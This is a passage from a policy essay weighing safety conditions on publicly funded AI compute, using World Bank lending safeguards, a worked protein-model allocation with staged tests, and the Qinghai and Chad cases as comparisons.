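The publication clauses could work against a safety condition. The University of Bristol requires Isambard-AI users to share "useful results" with the public and make all results freely available. LUMI requires users to release their research results, preferably for peer review, unless a contract or other agreement provides otherwise. ACCESS awards computing time for open research meant for publication.

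These are good rules for most science, since taxpayers paid for the machine and other researchers can check work only if they can see it. But suppose a team trains a model on protein data and finds that it is good at designing toxins. The terms do not specify whether the team's results include the weights. The team could publish a paper and withhold the weights, probably without penalty, but at Isambard-AI this would rely on a generous reading of the terms. At LUMI, the team could ask for an exception.

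The problem could become more serious at the AI Gigafactories, the much larger European centres now out to tender. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows EuroHPC JU to give free computing time to projects that develop "open-frontier AI models", which it will select in an EU-wide competition. Public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe must then get wide access to these models. Developers could provide this access over the internet without publishing the weights. Still, the models most likely to have dangerous capabilities would be among those the public funder most wants to spread.

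A facility that wanted to limit the release of weights would therefore have to amend its publication rule as well as add a safety rule. The amendment could, for example, let users delay or restrict release if a test gave a worrying result. Without an amendment, a user who held back weights for safety reasons could be in breach of contract.

### Reports and penalties

The reporting duties are light. In its 2024 call, EuroHPC JU required a final report within three months of the end of an allocation, covering the results and how well the computing service had worked. If a team failed to submit one, EuroHPC JU could refuse future applications from anyone on the team. Empire AI requires a brief report and a single slide within one month, and gives no further allocation without them. General pages such as EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* still list only three commitments for users: to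 acknowledge the machine in publications, help with events that publicise results, and submit a report.

Asking teams to list the tests they ran on their models in a final report would take little effort, but the answers would come too late to prevent much, since a team may have published its model months earlier. LUMI has a better-timed checkpoint at the halfway mark, when it takes back some hours from projects that have used too few and gives them to others. This is meant to avoid a rush in the final months, but staff could also check on safety then, while the team still needs its remaining hours.

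On paper, the penalties are severe, though facilities may not be willing to impose them. The University of Bristol can stop any program to protect its legitimate interests, close the accounts of a user who commits a serious breach, and sue for its losses, including damage to its reputation. Its users must also cover the cost of any claims outsiders bring over their use of the machine, while the university limits its own liability to £1,000 in most cases. LUMI can close an account without notice if it has good reason to suspect a breach. Empire AI can close one at any time for a breach, and may inform the project leader, the user's institution or the police.

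Facilities can also change the rules while a project is running. LUMI told all users to accept its new terms by April 12, 2026, or lose access. LUMI has to give two weeks' notice of a change. The University of Bristol promises advance notice of material changes, and Empire AI doesn't promise any. A development bank, by contrast, needs the borrower's consent to change a signed loan agreement. A facility could introduce a safety condition within weeks, although users would have a fair complaint if it added expensive work to a project they had already planned.

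### How facilities judge applications

EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which is still open, promises a focus on "ethical Artificial Intelligence". The three criteria for judging proposals are excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan, so none of them is ethics or safety.

The 2024 call used the same three criteria and gives an idea of how the scoring works. Two independent experts scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and a proposal needed at least 3 on every criterion and at least 10 in total. Those that passed received computing time in order of arrival until the hours ran out. An expert who thought a model dangerous could presumably have given its proposal a low impact score, but a brilliant and risky proposal could also have scored very well on impact.

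EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) lets research projects that already have EU funding skip this review entirely and gives them priority. This saves time, and those projects have already gone through a grant review. But the grant review may have taken place before anyone knew exactly what model the team would train.

Small firms can get computing time quickly. For the smallest European allocations, the check of eligibility and technical fit takes at most two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access*. The next size up provides up to 50,000 GPU-hours, five times the British entry-level award, and EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days. Four days is too short to assess a new model properly, but staff could use that time to sort applications into risk classes, as the World Bank does with its projects, and hold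 back only the few that need a closer look.

Britain asks for more, at least from its biggest projects. UKRI's large AI for Science call lists responsible research among its criteria, so reviewers have to consider it before they award computing time. But a criterion affects only who gets an allocation, and development banks did their weakest work after approval.

The terms of use may partly fill this gap. Isambard-AI users may run only the project they described to the university, and must run it as described. ACCESS, Empire AI and LUMI also tie users to the approved project or purpose. If an applicant promised to test a model at two points during training, training it without those tests would arguably breach the terms. A funder could therefore get something close to a bank's commitment plan by asking applicants to list their safety measures, with dates. This would require a new question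 on the application form, but perhaps no change to the terms of use. The argument is weaker for promises about publishing the model later, because these clauses govern what people do on the machine.

### The American plan for ethics review

The United States came closest to building this kind of review into a public facility. The task force that Congress asked to design the NAIRR recommended an ethics advisory board in its final report of January 2023. The board would help develop criteria for judging proposed research by its effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The task force also wanted all users to take regular training on these subjects.

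This plan would have given a group of people the job of asking what harm a project might do, and set a point at which they had to ask. It did not provide for testing models for dangerous capabilities, and a project could have respected everyone's privacy while producing a model that helps people make weapons. Safety questions could have been added to the group's list later with little extra work.

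The pilot that opened a year later treated the theme mainly as a subject for research, and its first call was for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The NAIRR relies on many suppliers, which have their own rules, and some of its university machines also serve ACCESS. The ACCESS policy does not require an ethics review or ethics training. Project leaders must vet the people they add, but only to confirm their identity and check that no research security ban applies to them. The new NAIRR operations centre could revive both of the task force's ideas through its common portal and user training, without waiting for each supplier to act.

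### Rules still to be written

The European gigafactories have no users yet, and EuroHPC JU's governing board will set the conditions for using the EU's share of their computing time. Under the 2026 regulation, the board must open this time to users in eligible countries, reserve some of it for EU-funded research, and make it free for some users, including public bodies and small firms doing innovation work. None of these requirements is a safety condition. But the board can set conditions in general and can write specific rules for security-related projects, so it could probably add a safety condition without a new law.

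Such a condition would cover only part of each site. The EU may pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match what it pays. Public users get computing time in proportion to the public share of the funding. If the EU pays the maximum and the states match it exactly, conditions on public time would cover about a third of the machine. A company that did not want to meet those conditions could try to buy time from the other two-thirds.

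The regulation also gives every gigafactory a public governance body, which must approve any access agreement with a non-EU entity that might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests. This veto covers the whole gigafactory, though the public pays for only a share of it. The veto concerns who the customer is, not what the customer trains, but it shows that the Council of the European Union was willing to control some private use of the machine.

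CalCompute has the broadest mandate of these facilities. California's law includes safe and ethical AI among its aims, while the other facilities were founded mostly to support research and competitiveness. The law leaves it to the CalCompute consortium to turn those aims into duties for users. The consortium could recommend anything from a sentence about responsible use to mandatory tests before a model's release.

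With its deadline of January 1, 2027 approaching, the consortium has no funding on record and no report in the state's register.

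## Four views on safety conditions for public compute

Whoever writes the rules for CalCompute or the European gigafactories will have to decide how much to require of users. Most writing on the subject supports one of four positions. The first is that access should carry safety conditions. The second is that conditions should be few, because governments pay for public compute to help people who could not otherwise get it. Critics of the development banks take a third position, that conditions achieve little unless the people harmed can enforce them. The fourth is that a facility should rely on its users' own institutions and on general law.

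Researchers in AI governance have written directly about conditions on public compute. The argument about enforcement comes from people who studied loans, so applying it to a supercomputer goes beyond what they wrote.

### Access should carry safety conditions

The case for safety conditions begins with the difference in how easily a developer's inputs can be controlled. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why computer chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the methods by which a model learns. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once someone has published them, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to an encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Because chips are physical objects, their owner can count them, measure how much calculation they do, and cut off a user. Only one team can use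 a chip at a time. A large training run also needs so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide.

Most of this is true of a public facility, which knows who its users are and counts their GPU-hours. The argument about chip supply doesn't carry over. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. This gives leverage to governments that can influence chip supply, but not to a university that runs one supercomputer and has to compete with commercial suppliers of computing time.

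Regulators in most industries wait until someone sells or uses a harmful product. Sastry and colleagues say the reason to act earlier, during training, is that a finished model is very hard to track. A single copy can run on relatively few chips, developers can post the weights online, and criminals or hostile states can steal them. If someone uses a model to design a new pathogen, the design can spread much further than the model did.

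They discuss oversight of subsidised compute only in a footnote. They expect the overwhelming majority of academic and nonprofit users to do useful work. But because badly supervised science funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields, they say subsidised compute must "still be subject to oversight".

In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022), Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that the American facility ask for more care from projects that receive more compute. They reasoned that AI systems tend to perform better when trained with more compute, and that more capable systems can do more good and more harm. They considered going by a model's intended use instead, but a model built for one purpose can often serve another.

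Under their scheme, a project with a small allocation would describe its plans and sign a code of conduct, and the facility would make spot checks. A project with a very large allocation would face an extended review and rules on publication. It might also need an outside audit or a "red team" exercise, in which people deliberately try to make the model do harm. Another option was to let a few dozen researchers try the model first and pay them for any flaws they found.

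Heim and Anderljung (2022) made the same proposal to a British government review in *Future of Compute Review*. The published review left it out, which Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues called a missed opportunity in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. They wanted the AI Research Resource to ask users of large amounts of compute to demonstrate responsible use or accept outside scrutiny, and to exempt most other research. In another submission, *Future of compute review*, AI governance experts proposed tiered rules and also requested more academic compute, so they evidently considered conditions compatible with wider access.

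Heim and Anderljung helped to write four of these five documents, so the support is narrower than it looks. But the idea has some backing elsewhere. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* recommends that advanced computing nations encourage responsible practices in exchange for access to public compute.

The weak point is using compute to measure danger. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls, yet they list small specialised models with dangerous abilities among the limits of their approach. Heim and Anderljung partly address this problem by suggesting different thresholds for different fields. The best protein-folding models, for instance, need much less compute than the best language models.

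### A million GPU-hours, step by step

Heim and Anderljung list possible requirements but do not arrange them into a procedure. The stages of a World Bank loan provide one, although copying them would go beyond the original proposals.

Suppose a team at a British university wants to train a model on protein and genome sequences to design enzymes that break down plastic. The team receives 1,000,000 GPU-hours, the larger of the two awards in the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), a call for scientific AI projects that covered engineering biology. Applicants had to show that they had used GPUs before.

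A recent GPU can perform roughly 10^15, or a million billion, calculations a second. In practice chips often have to wait for data or for each other, so assume that they reach 40% of this speed. The allocation then provides:

1,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 operations

That is about 4% of the compute Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, and about a seventh of the level at which the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act normally begin. The actual training run would be somewhat smaller, since the team will spend some of its hours on trials and failed attempts. Isambard-AI could supply the whole allocation in about eight days if it used all its GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, the allocation would be worth $3 million.

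**Risk class.** Staff at the facility first give the project a risk class, as World Bank staff do with a dam. A large computing allocation leads staff to look more closely, but it does not determine the class. The planned training data includes the genomes of viruses that infect people, so staff classify the project as high-risk.

**Assessment.** The team then assesses the possible harm, as a borrower does before a loan. Because the project is high-risk, the team must bring in an independent specialist, in this case a biosecurity expert from another university. The expert checks whether the model could help someone design a toxin or make a virus more infectious. This concern has some precedent. Heim and Anderljung describe scientists who told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. It found several that it predicted to be more toxic than publicly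 known chemical weapons.

As with a loan, the first step is to try to avoid the harm. The team realises that it does not need the genomes of human viruses to design enzymes for plastic, and agrees to remove them from the data. This takes little effort and probably removes much of the danger. But somebody who obtained the finished model could train it further on those genomes, so the project still needs tests and a rule on the weights. The facility publishes a summary of the assessment before making the award, as the Bank does with its borrowers' drafts, but leaves out details that might help someone misuse the model.

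**Commitment plan.** The facility and the team next agree on a commitment plan, which becomes part of the award agreement, just as a development bank's plan becomes part of the loan agreement. It specifies who is responsible for each duty, when the team must filter its data by, who will run the tests, and which results would stop the project. The two sides should set these stopping criteria in advance, because after months of work both will want the model to pass. The plan also gives the facility a deadline, perhaps ten working days, to respond to each test, since the team could otherwise lose weeks waiting.

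**Instalments.** The facility releases the hours in three parts, with a test before each.

| Instalment | GPU-hours | Operations | Test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.4 × 10^23 | Confirm that the data contains no human viruses, and try out the danger tests on an existing model |
| 2 | 400,000 | 5.8 × 10^23 | Run the danger tests on the first saved version of the new model |
| 3 | 500,000 | 7.2 × 10^23 | Repeat them on the latest saved version |

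These tests copy the conditions a borrower must meet before the Bank releases money. In one test, the team might have the model predict how certain mutations affect a human virus, choosing mutations whose effects laboratories have already published. The team could then measure a dangerous ability without creating new dangerous knowledge.

Suppose the model does much better than expected on this test just before the third instalment. Staff withhold the remaining hours and set a deadline for a remedy, such as removing related viruses from the data and going back to an earlier saved version of the model. If the team refuses, the facility cancels the rest of the allocation. A development bank can suspend and cancel a loan in much the same way. The largest instalment comes last so that the facility still holds half the hours when the most informative result arrives.

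At the end, the team submits a final report, the counterpart of a loan's completion report. It includes another round of tests, since the third instalment will have changed the model. The facility needs to know what the finished model can do, so it would not be enough for the team to confirm that it carried out each step.

**Publication of weights.** The last condition covers the model's weights and has to continue after the team has used all its computing hours. The nearest equivalent in lending is a duty that outlasts the final payment, like those the World Bank's top lawyer said India still owed after it gave up the Narmada money. If the finished model passes its tests, the team may publish the weights. If it fails, the facility could host the model and let other researchers send it requests without obtaining a copy. Heim and Anderljung recommend this kind of access for models that people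 could misuse. The host can watch for suspicious use and block some answers, such as any molecule whose predicted toxicity is above a set level.

Hosting would also give a team a reason to keep its promises after its allocation ends, because the facility would still be providing a service the team wants. This would not help if the team had already copied the weights to its own computers, so the plan would have to specify who may hold copies.

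The old World Bank safeguards cost about 5% of the Bank's financing. At the same share of the award, the full procedure would cost $150,000, which could pay for the outside expert and a good deal of staff time. The same share of a $30,000 entry-level British allocation is $1,500, which would cover a short form and perhaps a conversation, but no independent assessment. The full procedure therefore makes sense only for a small number of large or unusually risky projects.

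### Conditions should be few

People who want few conditions start from the purpose of public compute. A British minister, Baroness Lloyd, told parliament in February 2026 that the AI Research Resource was free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small firms, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Public AI Network's *Public AI White Paper* argues more broadly for public investment in AI so that societies can create the technologies that shape their lives rather than merely consume them. On this view, each applicant deterred by a safety form is a small failure of the policy.

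Some facilities have tried hard to keep their forms short. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, a call for an early round of projects on Isambard-AI, had 17 questions and promised a rapid decision by a panel of AI researchers. Adding an independent assessment and three rounds of tests would make such a scheme slower and more demanding for applicants.

The best evidence about the burden comes from American science. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) found that federal rules had grown until they hindered research and took up time and expertise. Researchers spend more than 40% of their federally funded research time on regulatory and administrative matters, according to FABBS's *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), a summary by a group that represents behavioural and brain scientists.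 The figure covers every kind of federal requirement, so it doesn't measure how much time a safety condition on compute would take. The burden grew as agencies added rules without coordinating them, and each rule may have seemed to take little time by itself.

A fixed amount of paperwork burdens small users most. If a safety assessment takes two weeks, it uses about 15% of a doctoral student's three-month allocation. The companies that train the most powerful models mostly use private machines and would not have to complete one. Conditions on public compute could therefore slow the users who pose the least danger and widen the gap that public compute is supposed to narrow.

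The same problem arises between countries. Sastry and colleagues, who favour oversight, admit that policymakers might prefer to keep compute in countries that can prevent its misuse. Those countries are mostly rich, so this would disproportionately deny compute to poorer ones. A shared African pool with demanding conditions might shut out the members with the fewest specialists, even though these members have the most to gain from sharing.

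A crude rule could also hurt safety research. A team that studies how models help people make weapons has to work with dangerous abilities, so the rule would flag it before almost anyone else.

Hardly anyone argues for no conditions at all. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends that facilities explore conditions on access, possibly including safety tests designed with regulators and standards bodies. Davies and Vipra also warn against requirements strict enough to deter valuable research. They worry most that private companies will capture the benefits of public spending, so they suggest that facilities might require users to publish their findings and share their trained models. Such a requirement would conflict with the limit on publishing weights in the plastic-enzyme project, and the publication clauses at Isambard-AI might conflict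 with it too.

Tiered rules address much of this case because they give the doctoral student few duties. They help less when a six-person start-up wins a million GPU-hours. The start-up would have all the duties without a university's staff to carry them out, and might need paid help from the facility.

### The people harmed must be able to enforce the conditions

Clark, who had worked with communities affected by World Bank projects, summed up this position with an old legal maxim, "a right without a remedy is no right at all." The World Bank's Inspection Panel could hear complaints from displaced people but could only investigate and report. The Bank's managers then wrote an action plan for responding to the findings, and in 1999 the Bank's board decided not to let the Panel monitor these plans.

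Clark proposed a separate unit to provide remedies. It would report to the board, include people who had lost their homes to development projects, and spend perhaps a tenth of the Bank's annual income. The Bank earned nearly $1.5 billion in 2001, so the unit would have had about $150 million a year. Using the Bank's income would have spared poor borrowers from paying for mistakes that were partly the Bank's.

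Bugalski's *The Demise of Accountability at the World Bank?* criticised commitment plans in particular, when the Bank's current framework was still a draft. The draft let borrowers finish some plans after approval and left more of the details to negotiation between borrowers and the Bank. The people who would lose their land might have little influence on those negotiations. The Bank would then check whether the borrower had carried out the plan, which is easier than finding out whether displaced families had recovered.

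Bugalski also criticized the timing, arguing that the Bank loses most of its leverage once it has signed the loan, because its main legal remedy is to suspend payments, which it rarely does. A bank that postpones the hard questions until after signing will therefore have little leverage to insist on answers.

The campaign group Accountability Counsel, which supports communities that bring complaints against development banks, reached a similar conclusion from a much larger set of cases. Its *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025) found completed commitments in only 10% of closed complaints, and calls remedy "a precondition for credible accountability". It recommends having communities help monitor the promises banks and their clients make, and setting clear penalties for breaking them.

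All of this work is about loans, but much of it applies to the plastic-enzyme project. Its commitment plan is an agreement between a facility that wants discoveries and a team that wants GPU-hours, and neither has much reason to tell outsiders about a disappointing test. If the model helped somebody make a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the agreement. To follow Clark and Bugalski, the facility would have to publish the conditions and enough of the results for outsiders to spot a breach. It would also have to let them complain and give someone independent of its managers the power to obtain a remedy.

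The comparison works best when the people at risk can be identified in advance. The British call also covers medical research, so a team might train a model on patient records from a few hospitals. If the model revealed private details, those patients would have a specific complaint and could ask that the facility stop hosting it. The potential victims of an engineered virus are much harder to identify in advance.

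Some harms also can't be repaired. Clark's unit could buy farmland for a displaced family, but no fund could undo an epidemic. For the worst risks, letting an outsider stop the next instalment would be more useful than promising compensation afterwards. Bugalski's argument for settling the important duties before signing therefore applies to compute better than Clark's proposal for a remedy fund.

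### Users' institutions and general law should do the work

Few people have defended this position in writing, although many facilities already follow it. Empire AI leaves research ethics to its member universities. The UK government told applicants for the million-hour awards that they were responsible for complying with subsidy law, and should get independent legal advice if they were unsure. Davies and Vipra come closest to stating the principle. In discussing how to stop private companies from capturing the value of public compute, they write that many of the right levers belong to research funders, universities and regulators.

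There is a good case for applying this to safety. A university hires its researchers, has often known them for years and can discipline them. Its authority covers their work on any machine and continues after an allocation ends. It may also already have an ethics committee and biosafety specialists, whereas a computing centre mostly employs people to run computers. A facility that built its own review system would have to recruit scarce experts to repeat work that others might do better.

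General law also has the advantage of covering private machines. If it required every developer of powerful biology models to test them, a company could not avoid testing by leaving the public facility and renting GPUs elsewhere.

Relying on existing bodies would also avoid adding another set of rules. The National Academies want agencies and research institutions to harmonise their requirements as far as possible. A British university team with a research grant already answers to its funder and its employer. If it also had to satisfy a supercomputer's safety office, it might have to describe the same risk on three different forms.

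Heim and Anderljung asked the British review to consider giving researchers money instead of compute, since researchers might know better than a central planner whether they need chips, data or staff. They also gave reasons for supplying compute, such as the lower prices a large buyer can negotiate. If governments chose to give money, the facility could no longer enforce safety conditions by withholding compute, and the conditions would have to come from the funder or the law.

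The main objection is that existing institutions may leave gaps. A biosafety committee used to reviewing experiments on living organisms may never hear about a project that involves only data, and a start-up may have no such committee. Universities also benefit when their researchers win big allocations and publish striking results, so they are not entirely neutral reviewers. As for the law, Sastry and colleagues expect any regulation of the most powerful models to include rules on how people use AI, but they think these rules would come too late for the worst risks unless other rules covered development.

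As a middle course, a facility could ask the plastic-enzyme team for evidence that a competent committee had reviewed the project, and carry out its own review only if no such committee existed. Some development banks do something similar when they accept a borrower's own laws and institutions (called "borrower systems") in place of the banks' rules.

### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about values. People can agree on all the facts and still differ on how much useful research to give up for a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. But the choice between the four views also depends on five questions of fact:

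1. Would users accept safety conditions, or would they take their projects elsewhere? Withholding compute gives a facility leverage only over people who cannot easily get it from someone else.
2. Would a facility enforce its conditions? The three instalments in the example are pointless if staff release the next one whatever the test shows.
3. Could a facility tell whether users comply? It can count GPU-hours exactly, but the count does not reveal what a model has learned.
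4. Would an independent complaints body get results for people who are harmed, or at least make the facility more careful?
5. Do users' institutions and general law already deal with the risks well enough, or would a facility's own rules add real protection?

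## Would users accept the conditions or go elsewhere?

A facility can attach safety conditions to computing time only if users want the time enough to accept them. Development-bank borrowers have faced the same choice for decades. Most accepted the safeguards, and some redesigned their projects to escape the strictest ones. A few gave up World Bank money, including India over the Narmada dam, China before its project began, and Chad after its oil was flowing.

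### China pays for its own resettlement

In 1999 the Bank was about to lend China money to reduce poverty in three western provinces. The part of the project in Qinghai province would move 57,775 poor farmers from high, dry land to a new irrigation scheme about 450 kilometres to the west. It would cost $40 million, part of it for a 40-metre dam and 85 kilometres of canals. Herders already used the new land, which was in a Tibetan and Mongolian autonomous prefecture, and the settlers would more than double the county's population.

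Public criticism began that April with an article by the Tibet Information Network. In June a US group, the International Campaign for Tibet, complained to the Inspection Panel on behalf of people in the area. The Bank's board approved the loan six days later, but barred all work and spending in Qinghai until it had considered the Panel's findings.

The World Bank Inspection Panel's *The Qinghai Project* (2000) found apparent violations of six Bank policies. Staff had put the project in the middle risk class before any of those responsible had visited the land the farmers would move to. Surveyors had questioned all 63 herding households that leased this land, but none of the 289 that crossed it with their animals twice a year. Only three Tibetan households in the destination area took part. People had to put their names on the forms, and some who told the investigators they opposed the project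 believed they were taking a great risk.

The Bank's managers proposed moving the project to the highest risk class and doing the missing studies. The World Bank's *Management Report and Recommendation in Response to the Inspection Panel Investigation Report* estimated that this would cost $2.1 million and take 12 to 15 months. Doing everything the Panel's findings implied would have cost $3.1 million and taken up to 18 months. China still thought the original risk class was right but agreed to the managers' plan. The plan would have cost about 5% of the $40 million, a share the Bank's evaluators later found typical for safeguards.

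The agreement collapsed at the board in July 2000. Most directors wanted the project to come back for their approval once the studies were complete. China's director, Zhu Xian, replied that his government accepted no conditions beyond those already agreed and would use its own money to carry out the project "in its own way". In his statement, published by the World Bank (2000), he complained that some shareholders were using compliance policies for political purposes. The New York Times' *China resettlement plan killed by World Bank’s rich nations* (2000) reported that the United States and other wealthy countries had applied heavy pressure, while leading borrowers took the other side.

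China had accepted the studies, their cost and a delay of at least a year. It refused a second vote that it might lose, and it could easily find $40 million elsewhere. The case is therefore good evidence that a borrower with its own money will reject an open-ended condition, but poor evidence that safeguards cost too much. The directors had a good reason to want the second vote, since a study does little good if nobody can stop the project when the results are bad. But they lost all say over the project once China withdrew.

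The plastic-enzyme team would be in a similar position before its third instalment of GPU-hours. It would probably be more willing to accept a test whose pass mark it had known from the start than a committee that could set new terms after seeing the result.

### Chad repays its loan

Landlocked Chad needed a 1,070-kilometre pipeline to the coast of Cameroon to export oil from its southern fields. ExxonMobil, which led the oil companies, made World Bank help a precondition for going ahead, according to Global Greengrants Fund's *World Bank abandons oil pipeline Chad Cameroon* (2008). This gave the Bank far more leverage than its small share of the funding would suggest. The project cost $3.7 billion, of which the Bank lent the two governments $92.9 million and the IFC lent another $200 million, according to GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters*. In return for the Bank's help, Chad had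 to pass a law reserving most of its royalties and dividends (82%, according to Halifax Initiative's *Bank pulls out of disastrous Chad-Cameroon pipeline*) for reducing poverty.

The first oil revenue arrived in 2003. On December 29, 2005, Chad's parliament relaxed the law, according to GlobalCapital's *World Bank suspends Chad loans*. Eight days later the Bank stopped new lending to Chad and suspended about $124 million it had already promised (Bretton Woods Project, *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad*, 2006). It also ordered a freeze on the London account that held oil money, the Mail & Guardian reported. Chad negotiated, and the two signed a new agreement in 2006. The government then failed again to spend enough on health, education and other priorities, according to a Bank statement reproduced in Climate Diplomacy's *World Bank cancel's oil deal with Chad* (2008).

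On September 5, 2008, Chad repaid the $65.7 million it still owed for the pipeline, and the Bank ended its support. Chad expected about $1.4 billion in oil revenue that year, according to Sudan Tribune's *World Bank cancels funding of Chadian oil pipeline* (2008), so the repayment equaled about 17 days of oil income.

The Bank was strongest before construction, when the oil companies would not build without it. Afterwards its threats lost force as Chad's income grew. The suspension and the frozen account still brought Chad back to negotiations, so critics went a little too far when they told GlobalCapital that the Bank had never had any means of enforcing the deal.

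The revenue law was also more like a policy condition than an ordinary safeguard, because it controlled how a government spent public money. A rule about compensating farmers along the route might have met less resistance.

The owner of a trained model, like the owner of a finished pipeline, can keep earning from it without the original funder. A compute facility may lose some of its leverage even before training ends. If it withheld the last 500,000 GPU-hours from the plastic-enzyme team, the team could copy the latest saved version of its model and finish training on rented machines for about $1.5 million, at $3 per GPU-hour. A well-funded company might do this, but a university group probably could not unless it found a partner.

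### How often safeguards put borrowers off

Dramatic exits are rare, so they give little idea of how many borrowers quietly stay away. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group tried to find out by surveying Bank staff and interviewing managers. Among the staff who led project teams, 38% had met clients who avoided a project, or dropped part of one, because of safeguards, and in Latin America more than half had. Another 18% said their team had changed a project to keep it out of the highest risk class. At the IFC, 47% of investment officers had met a client who wanted to avoid its standards because the client thought them too expensive or slow.

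These percentages count staff who had seen it happen at least once, so the share of projects lost could be much lower. Some changes also show that the safeguard has worked, as when a government moves a road to avoid a village. But one African government dropped a plan for water and sanitation in poor districts because it could not agree with the Bank on how to treat illegal squatters. The squatters, whom the rule was meant to protect, went without the new services.

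The evaluators also estimated what safeguards cost borrowers. In the 53 projects with usable data, the median was $5.9 million. The average was higher, at $13.5 million, because safeguards cost far more in a few projects. For high-risk projects, the median was $8.4 million. The Bank's regional advisers estimated that the Bank itself spent no more than $250,000 on safeguards for each high-risk project.

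Measuring the benefits was harder because few projects had recorded conditions beforehand, so the evaluators worked through hypothetical examples. In one, a road through African rainforest, environmental safeguards cost $9 million and produced benefits worth $330 million, 37 times their cost. Social safeguards on the same road cost $3.2 million and produced benefits worth between $2.6 million and $4.3 million, so they might not have paid for themselves, although some of their benefits had no price. These figures depend heavily on the value placed on a forest. They suggest that safeguards can be worth having but don't show that they usually are.

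Directors of the Bank's country programmes complained mostly about procedure. One said there was "no problem with the safeguard standards" and blamed how the Bank measured and administered them. Another thought the Bank had become too averse to risk, which used up staff time on both sides. A third called safeguards useful on very large projects but wanted to know how much they had contributed to results. The directors' job was to keep lending going, but their views fit the Qinghai case, where China accepted the studies and rejected the extra vote.

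Some clients wanted the safeguards. Of the managers interviewed, 15% knew of clients who sought a Bank loan because the Bank's approval made it easier to raise other money. The evaluators also found ten Chinese transport projects whose sponsors came to the Bank for its expertise, not its money, and then applied what they learned about safeguards to the whole sector. Evidently, a lender can have leverage over a borrower that doesn't need its money.

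### What competition does to conditions

Chris Humphrey argued in *The business of development* (2012) that the rise of middle-income economies had changed development lending, because their governments could now borrow from many sources. He uses the term "hassle factor" for the burdens of dealing with a development bank other than interest, including slow approvals, purchasing rules, financial checks and safeguards.

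Latin America is a good place to study how countries choose a lender, because its governments can borrow from several development banks. Humphrey and Michaelowa (2013), in *Shopping for Development*, compared three of them. Non-borrowing countries dominate the World Bank, borrowing countries control the Andean Development Corporation (CAF), and the two groups share power more evenly at the Inter-American Development Bank. Humphrey and Michaelowa argue that this balance of power helps explain why a country might prefer one bank to another.

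Borrowers may have to pay more for an easier process. Humphrey (2023) points out in *Tapping the potential of borrower-led multilateral development banks* that banks controlled by borrowers find it harder to raise money. This tends to make their loans more expensive, but several of these banks have still grown very quickly. Some governments therefore seem willing to pay more interest for less hassle, or for more control over the lender. But this comparison cannot separate the effect of safeguards from everything else that makes a loan slow. That would require comparing similar projects at the same banks, some with resettlement and some without.

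China has become another large alternative, and Latin American countries used it heavily without abandoning the World Bank. Albright's *What's in it for Borrowers?* reports that they borrowed $132 billion from Chinese development lenders and $155 billion from the Bank between 2008 and 2019.

Competition can also weaken conditions without anyone leaving. Diego Hernandez tested this in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017), using data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013. Each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid went with about 15% fewer conditions on World Bank loans. These conditions are policy reforms that the Bank negotiates for each loan, whereas safeguards come from standing rules, so staff cannot simply drop one to win a borrower. Even for policy reforms, the link might partly reflect which countries China chose to help.

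Standing rules can still change under pressure. While the World Bank was rewriting its safeguards, Anders (2014) reported in *No easy path for the World Bank's safeguards* that more flexible rules might help it lend faster and stay competitive with new, well-funded banks. The draft let borrowers deal with some risks after approval, and the final framework kept this provision. Competition was only one of the reasons, as Bank officials also argued that countries recovering from war should not have to meet every standard before borrowing.

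Managers of a public compute facility might be tempted in the same way. If the facility's success depends on how many start-ups it attracts, they may shorten the safety form as soon as a rival facility offers one that is quicker to complete.

### The borrowers' objection and the reply

Borrowing governments consider this unfair because rich shareholders vote for strict safeguards that please voters and campaigners at home, while borrowers pay for the studies and wait longer for roads. The evaluators' figures partly support this view. A borrower typically spent millions of dollars on safeguards for a high-risk project, while the Bank spent a few hundred thousand at most. People in other countries also benefit from a protected rainforest without paying to protect it.

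But governments often escape the harm a project does too. No official in Beijing or Xining stood to lose a grazing route, and the surveyors did not question the herders who did. Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president during the rewrite, said that communities in Latin America wanted even stronger language on indigenous peoples, while African governments objected to being asked about the subject at all. The demand for strict rules did not come only from rich countries. Shareholders whose guarantees make cheap loans possible can also reasonably refuse to finance harm, even to people who have no vote at the Bank.

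This reply justifies having safeguards, but it doesn't settle who should pay for them. The Bank's managers had hoped to find grants for the Qinghai studies. A compute facility could similarly pay for the outside expert and add free GPU-hours for the safety tests. Users' main reasons to leave would then be delay, secrecy and limits on using the model. Users from poorer states in a shared pool would also have less reason to complain that richer members had imposed a cost on them, though they might still prefer their own countries' rules.

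### What an allocation is worth

Commercial clouds rent recent NVIDIA GPUs for roughly $2 to $5 an hour, depending on the chip, the supplier and the length of the contract. Replacing an allocation of 1,000,000 GPU-hours would therefore cost $2 million to $5 million.

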